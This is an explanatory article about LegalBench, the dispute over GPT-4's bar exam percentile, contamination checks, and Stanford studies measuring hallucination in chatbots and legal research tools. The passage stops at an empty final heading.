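# Diego Zambrano, LegalBench and the measurement of legal competence in language models

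## Diego Zambrano's research and the design of LegalBench

LegalBench is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Its 162 tasks test which kinds of legal reasoning language models can do. A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to a prompt. Forty lawyers, legal scholars and computer scientists, including Stanford Law School professor Diego Zambrano, released LegalBench in August 2023. In one task, the model reads a contract clause and answers whether it gives a party the right to audit the other side's books. In another, the model reads a few sentences about a lawsuit and decides whether a federal court may hear the case.

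A score on such a set is informative only to the extent that the tasks measure the ability they are said to measure, which test designers call construct validity. For example, labeling audit clauses correctly does not show that a model could advise a client on whether to accept one, however many clauses it labels. Contamination can also inflate scores. If the test questions or their answers were in the model's training data, the model can score well by recall without being any better at the task. Both problems affect any claim that a model is legally competent, whether the evidence is a benchmark, a bar exam or a lawyer's opinion of a memo.

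### Software in litigation and in the study of statutes

Zambrano's main field is civil procedure, the rules for non-criminal lawsuits. His Stanford FSI faculty profile, *Diego A. Zambrano*, also lists transnational litigation and judicial federalism, the relation between state and federal courts. In civil procedure, machine learning is used in discovery, the stage before an American trial when each side can demand documents from the other. In large cases, lawyers label a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software learns from those labels to sort the remaining millions.

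Guha, Henderson and Zambrano (2022), in *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech*, catalogued six ways this process can go wrong through error or sabotage, some of which concern measurement. Parties show that their searches were thorough with statistics averaged over the whole collection, which can look good even when the software misses much of what matters in one subgroup of documents. Benchmarks made from large document stores also favour parties with many past cases, who can learn where a given algorithm fails and exploit it. The three concluded that abuse is possible but preventable, and that lawyers with the right technical help can supervise the software without handing the job over to engineers. Although they were writing about benchmarks for document search rather than for language models, their point about averages also applies to LegalBench.

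Zambrano's own research applies similar tools to a different body of text. Many American statutes contain a private right of action, a provision that lets an ordinary person sue to enforce the statute. For *Private Enforcement in the States* (2023), Zambrano worked with Austin Peters, Jeffrey Xia and Neel Guha, then a doctoral student in computer science and also LegalBench's first author. They used machine learning to find such provisions in the laws of all fifty states going back to 2003, and counted more than 3,500 by a conservative estimate. They then tested whether the leading explanation of the federal provisions, that Congress creates private rights of action when the other party holds the executive branch, also applies to the states. They found no statistically meaningful relationship of that kind, and no correlation with either party's control of the legislature.

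Keyword search cannot find these provisions because they share no standard wording. One statute gives a dismissed employee ninety days to "bring a civil action", and another makes an official "liable in a civil action", but neither contains the phrase "private right of action". A team of students cannot read everything either, since the state codes for 2021 alone run to about 440 million words.

Guha and Zambrano, in *The State Statutes Project* (2024), proposed using language models to annotate all state statutes, and tried the method on state laws that touch on foreign affairs. They first wrote a deliberately broad set of keywords for each category of law and used it to select candidates from the 2021 codes. A language model then classified each candidate as belonging to the category or not. They checked by hand a sample of the 553 sections classified as promoting a state's trade abroad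 and found about 80% correct. The model was also right about 60 of 78 enactments against boycotts of particular countries and 51 of 64 limiting the use of foreign law in state courts. For a much vaguer category, any statute with a "foreign relations ingredient", only about 60 of 100 sampled provisions qualified in their judgement, so they cut their estimate from 3,027 enactments to roughly 1,800.

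These checks cover what the system returned and do not estimate how many statutes it missed. Guha and Zambrano acknowledge that the keywords may have missed some, and they call the results preliminary.

The same question about statutes became part of LegalBench as *proa*, a task credited to Guha and Zambrano in which the model reads a statutory clause and answers whether it contains a private right of action. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) reports that the contributors constructed 100 clauses by hand, 50 with a private right and 50 without, taking inspiration from various state codes. It cites the fifty-state study only to explain why the skill is useful. By this account, the task does not use the study's data, though it shares the study's subject and two of its authors.

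LegalBench also influenced Zambrano's research. In 2024 Guha and Zambrano cited *proa* as a reason to trust language models with statutes, since at least twelve models had by then classified its clauses with more than 90% accuracy. Hand checks gave lower figures, between 60% and 80%, partly because "foreign relations ingredient" is a vaguer category than a right to sue. The proportion of wanted clauses also matters. Half of the *proa* clauses are positive, whereas wanted provisions are rare in a real code. Suppose a model is right about 90% of clauses of either kind, and reads 1,000 of which 50 are wanted. It will flag 45 wanted clauses and 95 unwanted ones, so about two thirds of its list will be wrong. A keyword filter helps by raising the share of wanted clauses in the pool, but no one could have seen the problem from the benchmark score alone.

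### How the authors built LegalBench

The project began in August 2022 with a short paper, *LegalBench*, which presented 44 seed tasks and invited lawyers and computer scientists to add more. Guha and colleagues later explained that the organisers had three complaints about the tests then available. Most were designed for older systems that needed separate training for each task. Others were professional exams, such as the bar exam, which do not always represent what people would use a language model for. Nearly all treated "legal reasoning" as a single thing, although lawyers recognise many kinds.

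Contributors could submit a task because it was "interesting" or "useful", in the words of LegalBench's website. An interesting task, such as an exercise from a law school course, tests a kind of reasoning that the contributor thinks worth measuring. A useful task resembles work that a firm or researcher might give to a machine. The organisers checked submissions for legal correctness. LegalBench draws on 36 separate datasets. Some were written for the project, some were coded by legal scholars for earlier studies but never released, and many were adapted from public datasets. From CUAD, a collection of annotated commercial contracts, the organisers made 38 yes/no tasks, one for each type of clause.

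Guha and colleagues sorted the tasks using IRAC (issue, rule, application, conclusion), the four steps American lawyers learn for analysing a problem. They illustrate it with an invented company, BusinessMart, which sells mostly in Texas, has its headquarters in California and runs a factory in Florida. Someone sues it in federal court, and the issue is where the company has its principal place of business. The rule comes from a Supreme Court case, *Hertz Corp. v. Friend*, which places it where the company's senior officers direct and control its activities. Application means connecting the rule to the facts by recognising that the chief executive and the board are such officers and that they work in California. The conclusion is that BusinessMart's principal place of business is in California.

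LegalBench turns these steps into four types of reasoning and adds two that fit IRAC poorly:

- Issue-spotting (17 tasks): deciding whether a set of facts raises a given legal question.
- Rule-recall (5 tasks): stating a rule, or answering whether it exists in a jurisdiction.
- Rule-conclusion (12 tasks): giving the outcome of a set of facts under a stated rule.
- Rule-application (the same 12 tasks): explaining how the rule leads to that outcome.
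- Interpretation (118 tasks): extracting information from a legal text, or classifying it.
- Rhetorical understanding (10 tasks): recognising what a passage of legal argument does, for instance whether a sentence overrules an earlier case.

These counts follow the paper's task-by-task list, which adds up to 162. A summary elsewhere in the paper gives slightly different figures, which don't add up to 162. Either way, the tasks are unevenly distributed. Nearly three quarters are interpretation tasks, and 86 of those 118 come from just three datasets of contracts and merger agreements. Of the 162 tasks, 112 are yes/no questions and only 7 call for free text. An average over all of LegalBench would therefore mostly measure how well a model classifies pieces of commercial documents. The sources can also be narrow within a task type. For example, 16 of the 17 issue-spotting tasks use posts from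 a legal advice forum on Reddit.

Many of the tasks are also easy for people. According to the description of *proa*, lawyers and law students should complete it with near-perfect accuracy. Another task asks how distinctive a trademark is. Its contributors doubt that anyone would use a language model for this in practice, and offer the task as a way to measure progress in reasoning. A model that does well on it has matched a competent student on one exercise, which is useful to know but doesn't show that the model can do the work clients pay for.

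To address contamination, Guha and colleagues sorted the tasks by whether the material had been online before. They list 101 of the 162 tasks as derived from datasets that other researchers had published, although the team often changed the format of the questions. Others, including *proa*, were original but already on the web. Because developers of commercial models disclose little about their training data, the team could not rule out that it included some of the tasks. For two tasks on case citations, they took the precaution of using only court opinions published after 1 January 2023, which most models of the time would not have been trained on.

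### Scoring, and the results of 2023

LegalBench scores its classification tasks by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of right answers within each class. It does this because the overall share of right answers can mislead badly. If 90 of 100 clauses are "no" and 10 are "yes", a program that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing would be expected to get, because it gets all of the "no" clauses right and none of the "yes" clauses.

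Because explanations need a human reader, a law-trained grader used an answer guide to mark each explanation in the rule-application tasks for correctness and for analysis. A correct explanation had to assert the right outcome and contain no error of law, fact, logic or arithmetic. The mark for analysis required the inferences that lead from the facts to the outcome. An explanation with an error failed on both counts. For example, if Alice sells Bob her bike, the question might be whether the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers sales of goods, governs the contract. An answer that only repeats the rule and says that the Code governs is correct but has no analysis. To earn the second mark, it has to mention that a bike is a good.

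Guha and colleagues tested 20 models between May and August 2023. Seventeen were small open models with up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The other three were commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude-1. Newer models have long since replaced them all, and the scores are now mainly of interest for their pattern. The table gives the three commercial models' average scores out of 100.

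| Type of reasoning | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue-spotting | 82.9 | 60.9 | 58.1 |
| Rule-recall | 59.2 | 46.3 | 57.7 |
| Rule-conclusion | 89.9 | 78.0 | 79.5 |
| Rule-application, correctness | 82.2 | 58.5 | 61.4 |
| Rule-application, analysis | 79.7 | 44.2 | 59.0 |
| Interpretation | 75.2 | 72.6 | 67.4 |
| Rhetorical understanding | 79.4 | 66.7 | 68.9 |

GPT-4, the strongest model of 2023, did best at drawing conclusions and worst at recalling rules. Its weakness at recall matters because a lawyer with a new case has to find the rule first, whereas the conclusion tasks supply it.

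Averages for a task type also obscure large differences between its tasks. Interpretation, for example, includes 38 tasks about short contract clauses, on which all three models had a balanced accuracy of at least 88%. It also includes tasks on supplier disclosures of one to two pages, where the average was around 75%, and multiple-choice questions about merger agreements, where GPT-4 scored 47.8%.

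The prompt also affected the scores. In a side experiment with GPT-3.5 on five tasks, plain-language instructions outperformed technical wording on four, by up to 21 points, and did substantially worse on the fifth. Changing the worked examples in the prompt made a significant difference to GPT-3.5's performance on six of eight tasks. When one of the small models had to identify sentences that overrule a case, it scored more than 20 points higher with the best set of examples than with the worst. A LegalBench score therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, and the team described its results as a lower bound.

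### Right answers with wrong reasons

In the 2023 results, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both scored higher on reaching the right conclusion than on explaining it. GPT-3.5 scored 78.0 for its conclusions, but only 58.5% of its explanations were free of errors and only 44.2% contained the necessary inferences. GPT-4 scored 89.9 for its conclusions, with 82.2% of its explanations free of errors and 79.7% containing the necessary inferences.

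These scores are not directly comparable. The conclusion scores are mostly balanced accuracy over whole test sets, while the explanation scores are plain proportions. For six of the twelve tasks, the grader read a sample of 30 explanations each, out of roughly 300 cases. GPT-4's eight-point gap between outcome and correct explanation is small enough for these differences to matter. It is much harder to attribute GPT-3.5's drop of more than thirty points, from outcome to adequate analysis, to them.

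Under diversity jurisdiction, federal courts can hear a dispute under state law if the parties are citizens of different states and the claim exceeds $75,000. In one test item, Sophia, from Nebraska, sues Ava, from Washington, for $34,000. GPT-3.5 answered that there was no jurisdiction, which is right, because the claim is too small. But it also wrote that the parties were not diverse "because Sophia and Ava are both from different states", which has the rule backwards. A scorer who checks only the final answer would give full marks. If Sophia had claimed $100,000, the same mistake would have led to the wrong answer.

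Explanations also failed when they lacked analysis. In another item, Kelly testifies that a witness told her after a crash that the driver, Henry, had been on his phone. The model must decide whether this is hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. GPT-4 correctly said yes and recited the elements of the rule. It did not explain how Henry's being on the phone bears on whether he drove negligently, the question in the case, and the grader gave it no credit for analysis.

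The hearsay task's contributors grouped its fact patterns by the kind of reasoning each requires. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Fact pattern | Cases | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct that communicates nothing (not hearsay) | 19 | 100 | 100 |
| Statement made in court (not hearsay) | 14 | 57 | 93 |
| Ordinary hearsay | 29 | 97 | 97 |
| Communication without words, such as pointing (hearsay) | 12 | 33 | 75 |
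| Statement not offered for its truth (not hearsay) | 20 | 25 | 45 |

GPT-4 classified about 78 of the 94 cases correctly, or 83%, but it scored below 50% in the last row. Suppose a mechanic told a driver that the brakes were failing, and the other side repeats the remark in court to show that the driver had been warned. The remark is not hearsay, because the warning counts whether or not the mechanic was right. Classifying such cases correctly requires attention to why a party offers the statement. A model that tends to answer "hearsay" whenever someone quotes words spoken out of court would get nearly all the ordinary cases right and many of these wrong. GPT-4's scores are consistent with that tendency but do not prove it. The groups are small, so one case changes the last row's score by five percentage points, and Guha and colleagues caution that they did not intend the groups for rigorous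 statistics. Still, the results show the weakness that Zambrano and two co-authors had described in discovery software a year earlier, in which a respectable average conceals failure on a subgroup.

### Limits that the authors state

LegalBench has no tasks on long documents because most models could take in only a few pages at a time when the project started, although contracts, filings and judicial opinions can run to hundreds of pages. It is entirely in English and leans heavily towards American law, especially federal law and contracts. Guha and colleagues say this limits what anyone can infer about other jurisdictions. It also has no tasks that test reasoning by analogy from earlier cases, a standard form of common-law argument.

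Each task also tests one type of reasoning in isolation. A student in a law exam has to spot the issue, recall the rule, apply it and conclude on the same facts, so an early mistake spoils the later steps. If a model had an independent 80% chance of getting each of three steps right, it would get all three right only about half the time, but no LegalBench task would measure that combined success rate.

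Every question has an answer that the contributors regarded as objectively correct. BusinessMart's officers plainly work in California. If half of them worked in Texas, lawyers could argue either side, and the case would not qualify for the benchmark. Because such disputes are common in legal practice, the team warned against using LegalBench scores as the sole justification for deploying a system, and advised anyone planning to deploy one to test it on data from their own use case.

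## GPT-4's bar exam score and the dispute over its percentile

In March 2023, five months before the release of LegalBench, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. The pass and the percentile ranking rest on different evidence, and the pass has held up much better.

### How GPT-4 earned 297 points

The Uniform Bar Exam, which most US states use to license lawyers, takes twelve hours over two days and is scored out of 400 points. Half of the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, with less than two minutes for each. Six essays are worth another 120. The last 80 come from two performance tests, each of which gives candidates 90 minutes to write a document such as a memo, using a file of facts and a small library of legal materials. The sections generally have no minimum score, so strong multiple-choice answers can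 make up for weak essays. Each state sets its own pass mark, from 260 in Alabama and Minnesota to 273 in Arizona.

*GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) describes the test behind OpenAI's announcement. Two of the four authors worked for Casetext, a legal AI company. The team gave an early version of GPT-4 the essays and performance tests from the July 2022 exam, which many state bars post online. For the multiple-choice section, they bought a full-length practice exam of past questions from the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the bar exam. They ran each version of the multiple-choice prompt three times and averaged the results. In the written sections, they gave GPT-4 one subquestion at a time because this produced more detailed answers.

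Two of the authors, a tenured law professor and a licensed attorney, marked the written answers together on a six-point scale, comparing them with the "representative good answers" that state bars publish from real candidates' papers. They also showed selected samples to peers, who gave them the same marks or higher.

GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, against an average of 68% for students. It averaged 4.2 out of 6 on both the essays and the performance tests. Katz and colleagues converted these results into 157 points for multiple choice, 84 for the essays and 56 for the performance tests. The total of 297 is above the pass mark in every state that uses the exam. The earlier ChatGPT model scored 213. GPT-4's weakest subject was civil procedure, Zambrano's field, with 61.1% on multiple choice and 3.5 out of 6 on the essay. One of its mistakes was about diversity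 jurisdiction after a necessary party joins a lawsuit.

The 140 written points are an approximation. They equal 70% of the available points, the same proportion as 4.2 out of 6. In a real exam, examiners scale the written scores so that their average and spread roughly match those of the multiple-choice section.

### Where the 90th percentile came from

A percentile is the share of a comparison group that scored lower, so it depends on who is in the group. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists a bar exam score of 298, one point more than Katz and colleagues reported, and places it at about the 90th percentile. The report cites score distributions for several other exams but not for the bar exam, and the National Conference of Bar Examiners does not publish one.

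Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for the source of the 90th-percentile figure. A footnote in the 2023 draft by Katz and colleagues said that GPT-4's score approached the 90th percentile on a chart from a recent sitting. Illinois used to publish such charts for its own, similar exam, and on the February 2019 chart, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile.

Many February candidates have already failed in July. In February 2021, Illinois had 426 repeat takers and 284 first-time takers. Repeat takers also do worse. In February 2023, 35% of them passed, compared with 62% of first-time takers. On the Illinois charts, the median score was about 264 in February and 282 in July.

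The same score on the same exam can have very different percentiles depending on the comparison group. Suppose ten people sit the exam for the first time in July and score 240, 255, 265, 275, 285, 292, 305, 315, 325 and 340. A score of 298 is higher than six of the ten, or 60%. If the pass mark is 270, seven of them pass, and 298 is higher than only three of those seven, or 43%. The three who failed retake the exam in February and score 250, 262 and 274, while two first-time takers score 280 and 310. In this group, 298 is higher than four of the five scores, or 80%.

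### Martínez's estimates

Martínez first replaced the February chart with the latest available July chart, which put GPT-4 at about the 68th percentile. He then tried to remove the remaining repeat takers, who nationally make up about 23% of July candidates and score about 16 points below first-timers on multiple choice.

No one publishes a distribution for first-timers alone, so he estimated one, assuming that scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. The published average for first-timers on multiple choice is 143.8. Since examiners scale the written sections to match, he doubled this to get 287.6 for the whole exam. For the spread, he used New York's pass mark and pass rate in the formula

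σ = (x − μ) / z

Here σ is the standard deviation, x the pass mark and μ the average. The value z is the pass mark's distance from the average in standard deviations, calculated from the share of candidates who fail. New York's pass mark is 266. If, for illustration, 27% of first-time candidates failed, z would be about −0.61 and σ about 35 points. GPT-4's 298 would then be 0.3 standard deviations above the average, at the 62nd percentile, which matches Martínez's estimate.

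Finally, he compared GPT-4 only with first-time test-takers who scored at least 270, the most common pass mark, and so could go on to practise law.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-timers (estimate) | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-timers who passed (estimate) | 45th | 69th | 15th |

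The article's abstract puts GPT-4 at about the 48th percentile among those who passed, but its results section and table put it at the 45th. His other figures support the lower number. He estimates that 31% of first-timers score below the passing score of 270 and 62% score below GPT-4's 298. So 69% pass, and 31 of every 69 who pass score below GPT-4, which is 45%.

The 15th percentile for writing is the least secure estimate. To get it, Martínez assumed that no one passes with a written score below 135, half of 270, and removed all scores below that. People can pass with weaker essays if their multiple-choice score makes up the difference. He concedes that the assumption is implausible but expects the errors in the two halves of the exam to balance out. The comparison still leaves out some people who passed with worse essays than GPT-4's, so GPT-4's rank among real passers was probably somewhat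 higher.

### Essay marks and prompts

All these percentiles depend on the score of 298 being correct. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test in 50 trials and got 75.6%, almost exactly the original result. He had more doubts about the written half. Official graders follow detailed guidelines for each question and first mark 30 practice essays, without knowing who wrote them, to make sure they apply the same standard. Katz and colleagues report no rubric and no training in bar exam grading, and their marking was not blind at first. The good answers they used for comparison had no scores, so matching one doesn't establish what mark an essay deserves.

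A small error in the score would change the ranking a lot, because many candidates have similar scores. Martínez calculates that if GPT-4's written score were nine points lower, its rank on that half would fall to the 24th percentile among first-time test takers and below the 5th among those who passed.

He also found that GPT-4's score depended on the prompt. It got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right with only the instruction "Please answer the following question", and 79.5% with a tailored prompt that included worked examples. Among first-timers, this moves its multiple-choice rank from about the 64th percentile to the 87th. OpenAI's figure for that half of the exam falls between these two scores. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how much the model's answers vary, made no significant difference.

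### The reply, and what survives

Katz and Bommarito rejected the criticism when Martínez's draft appeared. In Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), they called the 90th percentile a conservative estimate because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and compared it with candidates from before the pandemic, which may have set law students back. They also promised to clear up "points of confusion and misunderstanding" in their final version.

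The argument about the pandemic doesn't justify using the February data, since the July chart is from 2018 and also predates the pandemic. Neither argument accounts for the number of repeat takers. The final article's main text reports a score of 297 and compares it with the states' pass marks, but gives no overall percentile. For a claim about test-takers in general, Martínez's July and first-timer figures are better estimates than the 90th percentile, though they too rely on an Illinois chart and an assumed bell curve.

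GPT-4's pass is much less open to dispute than its percentile. Martínez uses a multiple-choice score of 158, which means GPT-4 needed only 112 on the written half to pass with 270. He estimates that only 3% to 5% of first-time takers score that low on the written half. For GPT-4 to have failed, the graders would have had to give its written answers more than 28 points too many, and Martínez agrees that only wildly inaccurate marking could overturn the result. Even with the bare prompt, GPT-4 would have passed with about 290.

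A percentile above the pass mark also measures people's ability poorly, because states require a passing score for a license and don't reward a higher one. In the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez compares this to a military fitness test that requires a seven-minute mile, where someone who could run faster may see no reason to train for it.

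### From a pass to competence

*GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), a press release from Katz's university, Illinois Tech, presented the result as proof that an AI program can perform complex legal tasks as well as humans or better. That claim goes far beyond passing the exam. A typical candidate has spent seven years at college and law school, and many states also require a separate ethics exam or a test on local law, so the bar exam is only part of what a state knows about that person. GPT-4 had no such record, so its pass had to count as evidence on its own.

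The exam also covers only part of a lawyer's work. Martínez notes that it tests general principles rather than the law of any particular state, and that practising lawyers do not answer multiple-choice questions. Even the performance tests, the most realistic section, supply all the law a candidate needs. Candidates do not have to find a case, check that it is still good law, or question a client whose story has gaps. GPT-4's false answers became a serious concern in legal research, and Katz and colleagues warned that it might invent sources and that people should supervise its use. LegalBench offers an alternative to exams by testing separate skills, but it also leaves out most of this work.

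Human candidates sit the exam without books, but Martínez argues that GPT-4 effectively takes it "open-book" because it was trained on so much text. AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, an article critical of OpenAI's use of exams, argues that a model that has seen many similar questions can succeed with shallower reasoning than a person needs, and that bar exams overemphasise subject knowledge, a strength of language models. On this view, the exam's construct validity for people does not extend to language models.

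The performance tests are some evidence against the strongest version of this argument. They are set in invented states, and their instructions warn candidates not to assume that a familiar-looking case is the one they remember. Katz and colleagues expected GPT-4 to bring in outside law and were surprised that it mostly did not. Recall alone would not produce that result. But there were only two such problems, and they marked the answers themselves.

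### What the contamination check could rule out

GPT-4 may have seen the exam questions in training. To check, OpenAI removed spaces and symbols from each question, picked three strings of 50 characters at random, and searched the training data for exact matches. It found none for the bar exam, but it found matches for 39% of the questions on the LSAT, the law school admission test.

This is good evidence against word-for-word copies of the questions, but OpenAI acknowledges that small changes in wording can hide a match. AI Snake Oil points out that the search would miss a question whose names and numbers had been changed. OpenAI also left the answers out of the search and did not check the much smaller dataset used to fine-tune the model after its main training. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a study of language models on the multiple-choice section, adds that outsiders cannot verify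 the result.

According to AI Snake Oil, GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, ten months before candidates first saw the July 2022 essay questions. This is some independent evidence that GPT-4 had not seen those questions in training. The multiple-choice questions came from earlier exams, so the main safeguards there were OpenAI's search for them in the training data and the fact that the practice exam was sold rather than posted free online.

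AI Snake Oil observes that any two bar exam questions resemble each other more than they resemble a lawyer's work. Practice on old questions could therefore raise a model's score without making it much more useful to a client, and even a perfect search would not solve this problem. Human candidates also take preparation courses to raise their scores, but they have usually had a legal education as well.

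### Newer models on other exams

GPT-4's result is more than three years old, and newer models have done well on law exams in other countries. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) tested models on Taiwan's bar exam, where candidates must reach a minimum score and finish in the top third. Five models met the threshold, and GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model Qwen3-235B came close to the average admitted candidate. However, the test left out the exam's Chinese essay, and two language models marked the written answers.

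Other results vary widely between models. *GPBam* (2026) tests how well models write complete legal opinions in German public law cases. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 76.4 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash 67.1, but the next model scored 43.8 and the median of the 32 models was 30.2. An expert's solution to a different case scored zero, so fluent legal prose alone earned no points.

*Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top human scores on four objective exams in India, including those for Delhi's judiciary. On three written papers, covering practice, ethics and leading cases, all five graders gave the human answers a higher total, by 9 to 50 marks. This resembles GPT-4's stronger showing on multiple choice than on essays, but the graders disagreed widely about how good the human answers were. Their marks for the human paper on practice and procedure ranged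 from 69 to 98, and four of the five found a gap between human and model on that paper that was smaller than this range.

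## Stanford's studies of false answers in chatbots and legal research tools

Lawyers constantly have to find cases and accurately report what the courts decided, a skill the bar exam doesn't test. A Stanford group around law professor Daniel Ho measured how often AI systems make mistakes in this work, first in general chatbots and later in commercial legal research tools. The group calls these mistakes hallucinations in both studies but defines the word differently in each. Zambrano wrote neither study, but Ho co-wrote both as well as LegalBench, and research fellow Faiz Surani co-wrote LegalBench and the study of commercial tools. That study also includes 20 questions copied word for word from one of LegalBench's rule-recall tasks.

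### Testing chatbots on real cases

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, tested how accurately four language models answered questions about American case law without access to outside sources. They drew 5,000 random cases each from the Supreme Court, the federal courts of appeals and the federal district courts. They inserted these cases into fourteen standard questions of increasing difficulty and ran more than 800,000 queries.

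- Low difficulty: whether the case exists, which court decided it, its citation, and who wrote the opinion.
- Moderate difficulty: whether the court affirmed or reversed the decision below, a quotation from the opinion, an earlier case it cites, and the year a later case overruled it.
- High difficulty: whether two cases agree, and a case's facts, procedural position, later history, core legal question and central holding (the ruling that later courts follow).

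For nine of the questions, the team could look up the answer in existing databases. They counted answers that conflicted with the record as hallucinations, but not refusals to answer.

The other five questions had no ready answer key. The team asked each one twice, at a temperature that let the answers vary, and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. If a model says first that a court upheld a contract and then that it struck the contract down, at least one answer must be false. The check misses mistakes that a model repeats, so Dahl and colleagues treat the results as lower bounds. Strictly, they are lower bounds on how often at least one of two answers is false. If each answer had an independent 40% chance of being wrong, 64% of pairs would include a wrong answer, and up to that share could contain a contradiction.

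The study's best-known figures cover only questions with known answers. GPT-4 hallucinated on 58% of them, GPT-3.5 on 69% and Meta's Llama 2 on 88%. Newer models have since replaced these 2023 versions.

The averages combine very different questions. GPT-4 was wrong about whether a court affirmed or reversed in 45% of Supreme Court cases and 50% of appeals cases, while random guessing would be wrong half the time. When asked whether a case existed, a model could score perfectly by always answering yes, because every case in the main test was real. Refusals also distort some rates. GPT-3.5 had a hallucination rate of 0% when asked to quote appeals court opinions, but 100% once the prompt included three worked examples, probably because it declined to answer until the examples showed it what an answer looked like.

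Overall, on questions with known answers, the models did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on district court cases. GPT-4 did not follow this pattern on every question. The figures are percentages of hallucinated answers, except in the last row, which gives the percentage of contradictory pairs.

| Question | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided the case? | 0 | 49 | 83 |
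| Who wrote the opinion? | 80 | 96 | 92 |
| What is its citation? | 69 | 47 | 27 |
| What is its central holding? | 60 | 83 | 77 |

The first row partly reflects how easy it is to guess the court. The citation in the prompt shows which series of law reports published the case. One series contains only Supreme Court cases, while 94 district courts share another.

Dahl and colleagues also asked the models questions with false premises, such as what a judge argued in a dissent that the judge never wrote. GPT-4 accepted the premise for 69% of Supreme Court cases and 84% of appeals cases. Llama 2 almost never did, but it often denied that the case or judge existed, and the team counted that as rejecting the premise.

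Few lawyers could name the author of a random district court opinion from 1950 either. A lawyer would look it up or admit not knowing, but these models usually answered anyway.

### Retrieval and the vendors' promises

In retrieval-augmented generation, the system first searches a database of cases, statutes and commentary for passages that seem relevant to a lawyer's question. It then adds those passages to the prompt, and the language model uses them to write an answer with links to the sources.

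LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate American legal research, and both promoted retrieval as an answer to hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?*. They point out that LexisNexis's claim is true only in the narrow sense that the links lead to real documents, which would also be true of a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question.

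Legal research tools can make mistakes both in finding sources and in using them. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, LexisNexis's tool relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term with similar wording. In another answer, it presented a rule on vehicle searches as good law and cited the case that had overruled it.

### How the tools scored on 202 questions

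Magesh and colleagues registered their questions publicly before the test, so they could not choose questions according to the results. Eighty of the questions were general research questions about doctrine, holdings and bar exam problems. Seventy had answers that depended on place or time, for example because federal appeals courts disagreed or the law had recently changed. Thirty asked for simple facts about cases. The last 22 had false premises. One of these asked for a case holding that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels.

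The team checked by hand whether each answer was correct and whether the cited sources supported it. For example, if the question is whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, "Yes" with a citation to *Obergefell v. Hodges* is accurate. "No" is a hallucination because it is false. "Yes" with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is also a hallucination because the source does not support the claim. "Yes" with no citation is incomplete, as is a refusal. Another reader independently marked 48 of the answers and agreed with the team 85% of the time.

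| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4, answering without retrieval, hallucinated on 43% of the questions. This suggests that retrieval helps, although the team also told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have raised its hallucination rate.

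Ask Practical Law AI had a low hallucination rate largely because it seldom gave a complete answer. About 46% of its complete answers contained a hallucination, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI.

Length matters too, because a single false claim makes the whole answer count as hallucinated. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219. One system that Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli tested in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) hallucinated only 1.5% of its individual claims, but its average answer contained 18 claims, and 20% of its answers contained at least one hallucinated claim.

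### A real case that holds the opposite

One of Westlaw's errors concerned people who obtain a loan by fraud. A court can order them to repay the lender's loss, minus the value of "any part" of the property returned. Westlaw's tool answered that giving the lender the collateral, such as a house, counts as returning part of the loan money, and that the Supreme Court held this in *Robers v. United States*.

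*Robers* is a real case that deals with this question, but the Court held the opposite of Westlaw's reading. The property in question is the money the bank lost, not the house. If the house is worth $200,000 when the bank takes it and $150,000 when the bank sells it, the borrower gets credit for $150,000 under *Robers*, rather than the $200,000 that Westlaw's reading would give.

A lawyer who only checked that *Robers* existed would have missed the error. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described the same problem with the Westlaw and Lexis tools. If asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity, an assistant might give a plausible answer and cite a real case that does not support it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues for judging every important claim by whether its source supports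 it for the relevant place, date and type of proceeding.

### The vendors' objections

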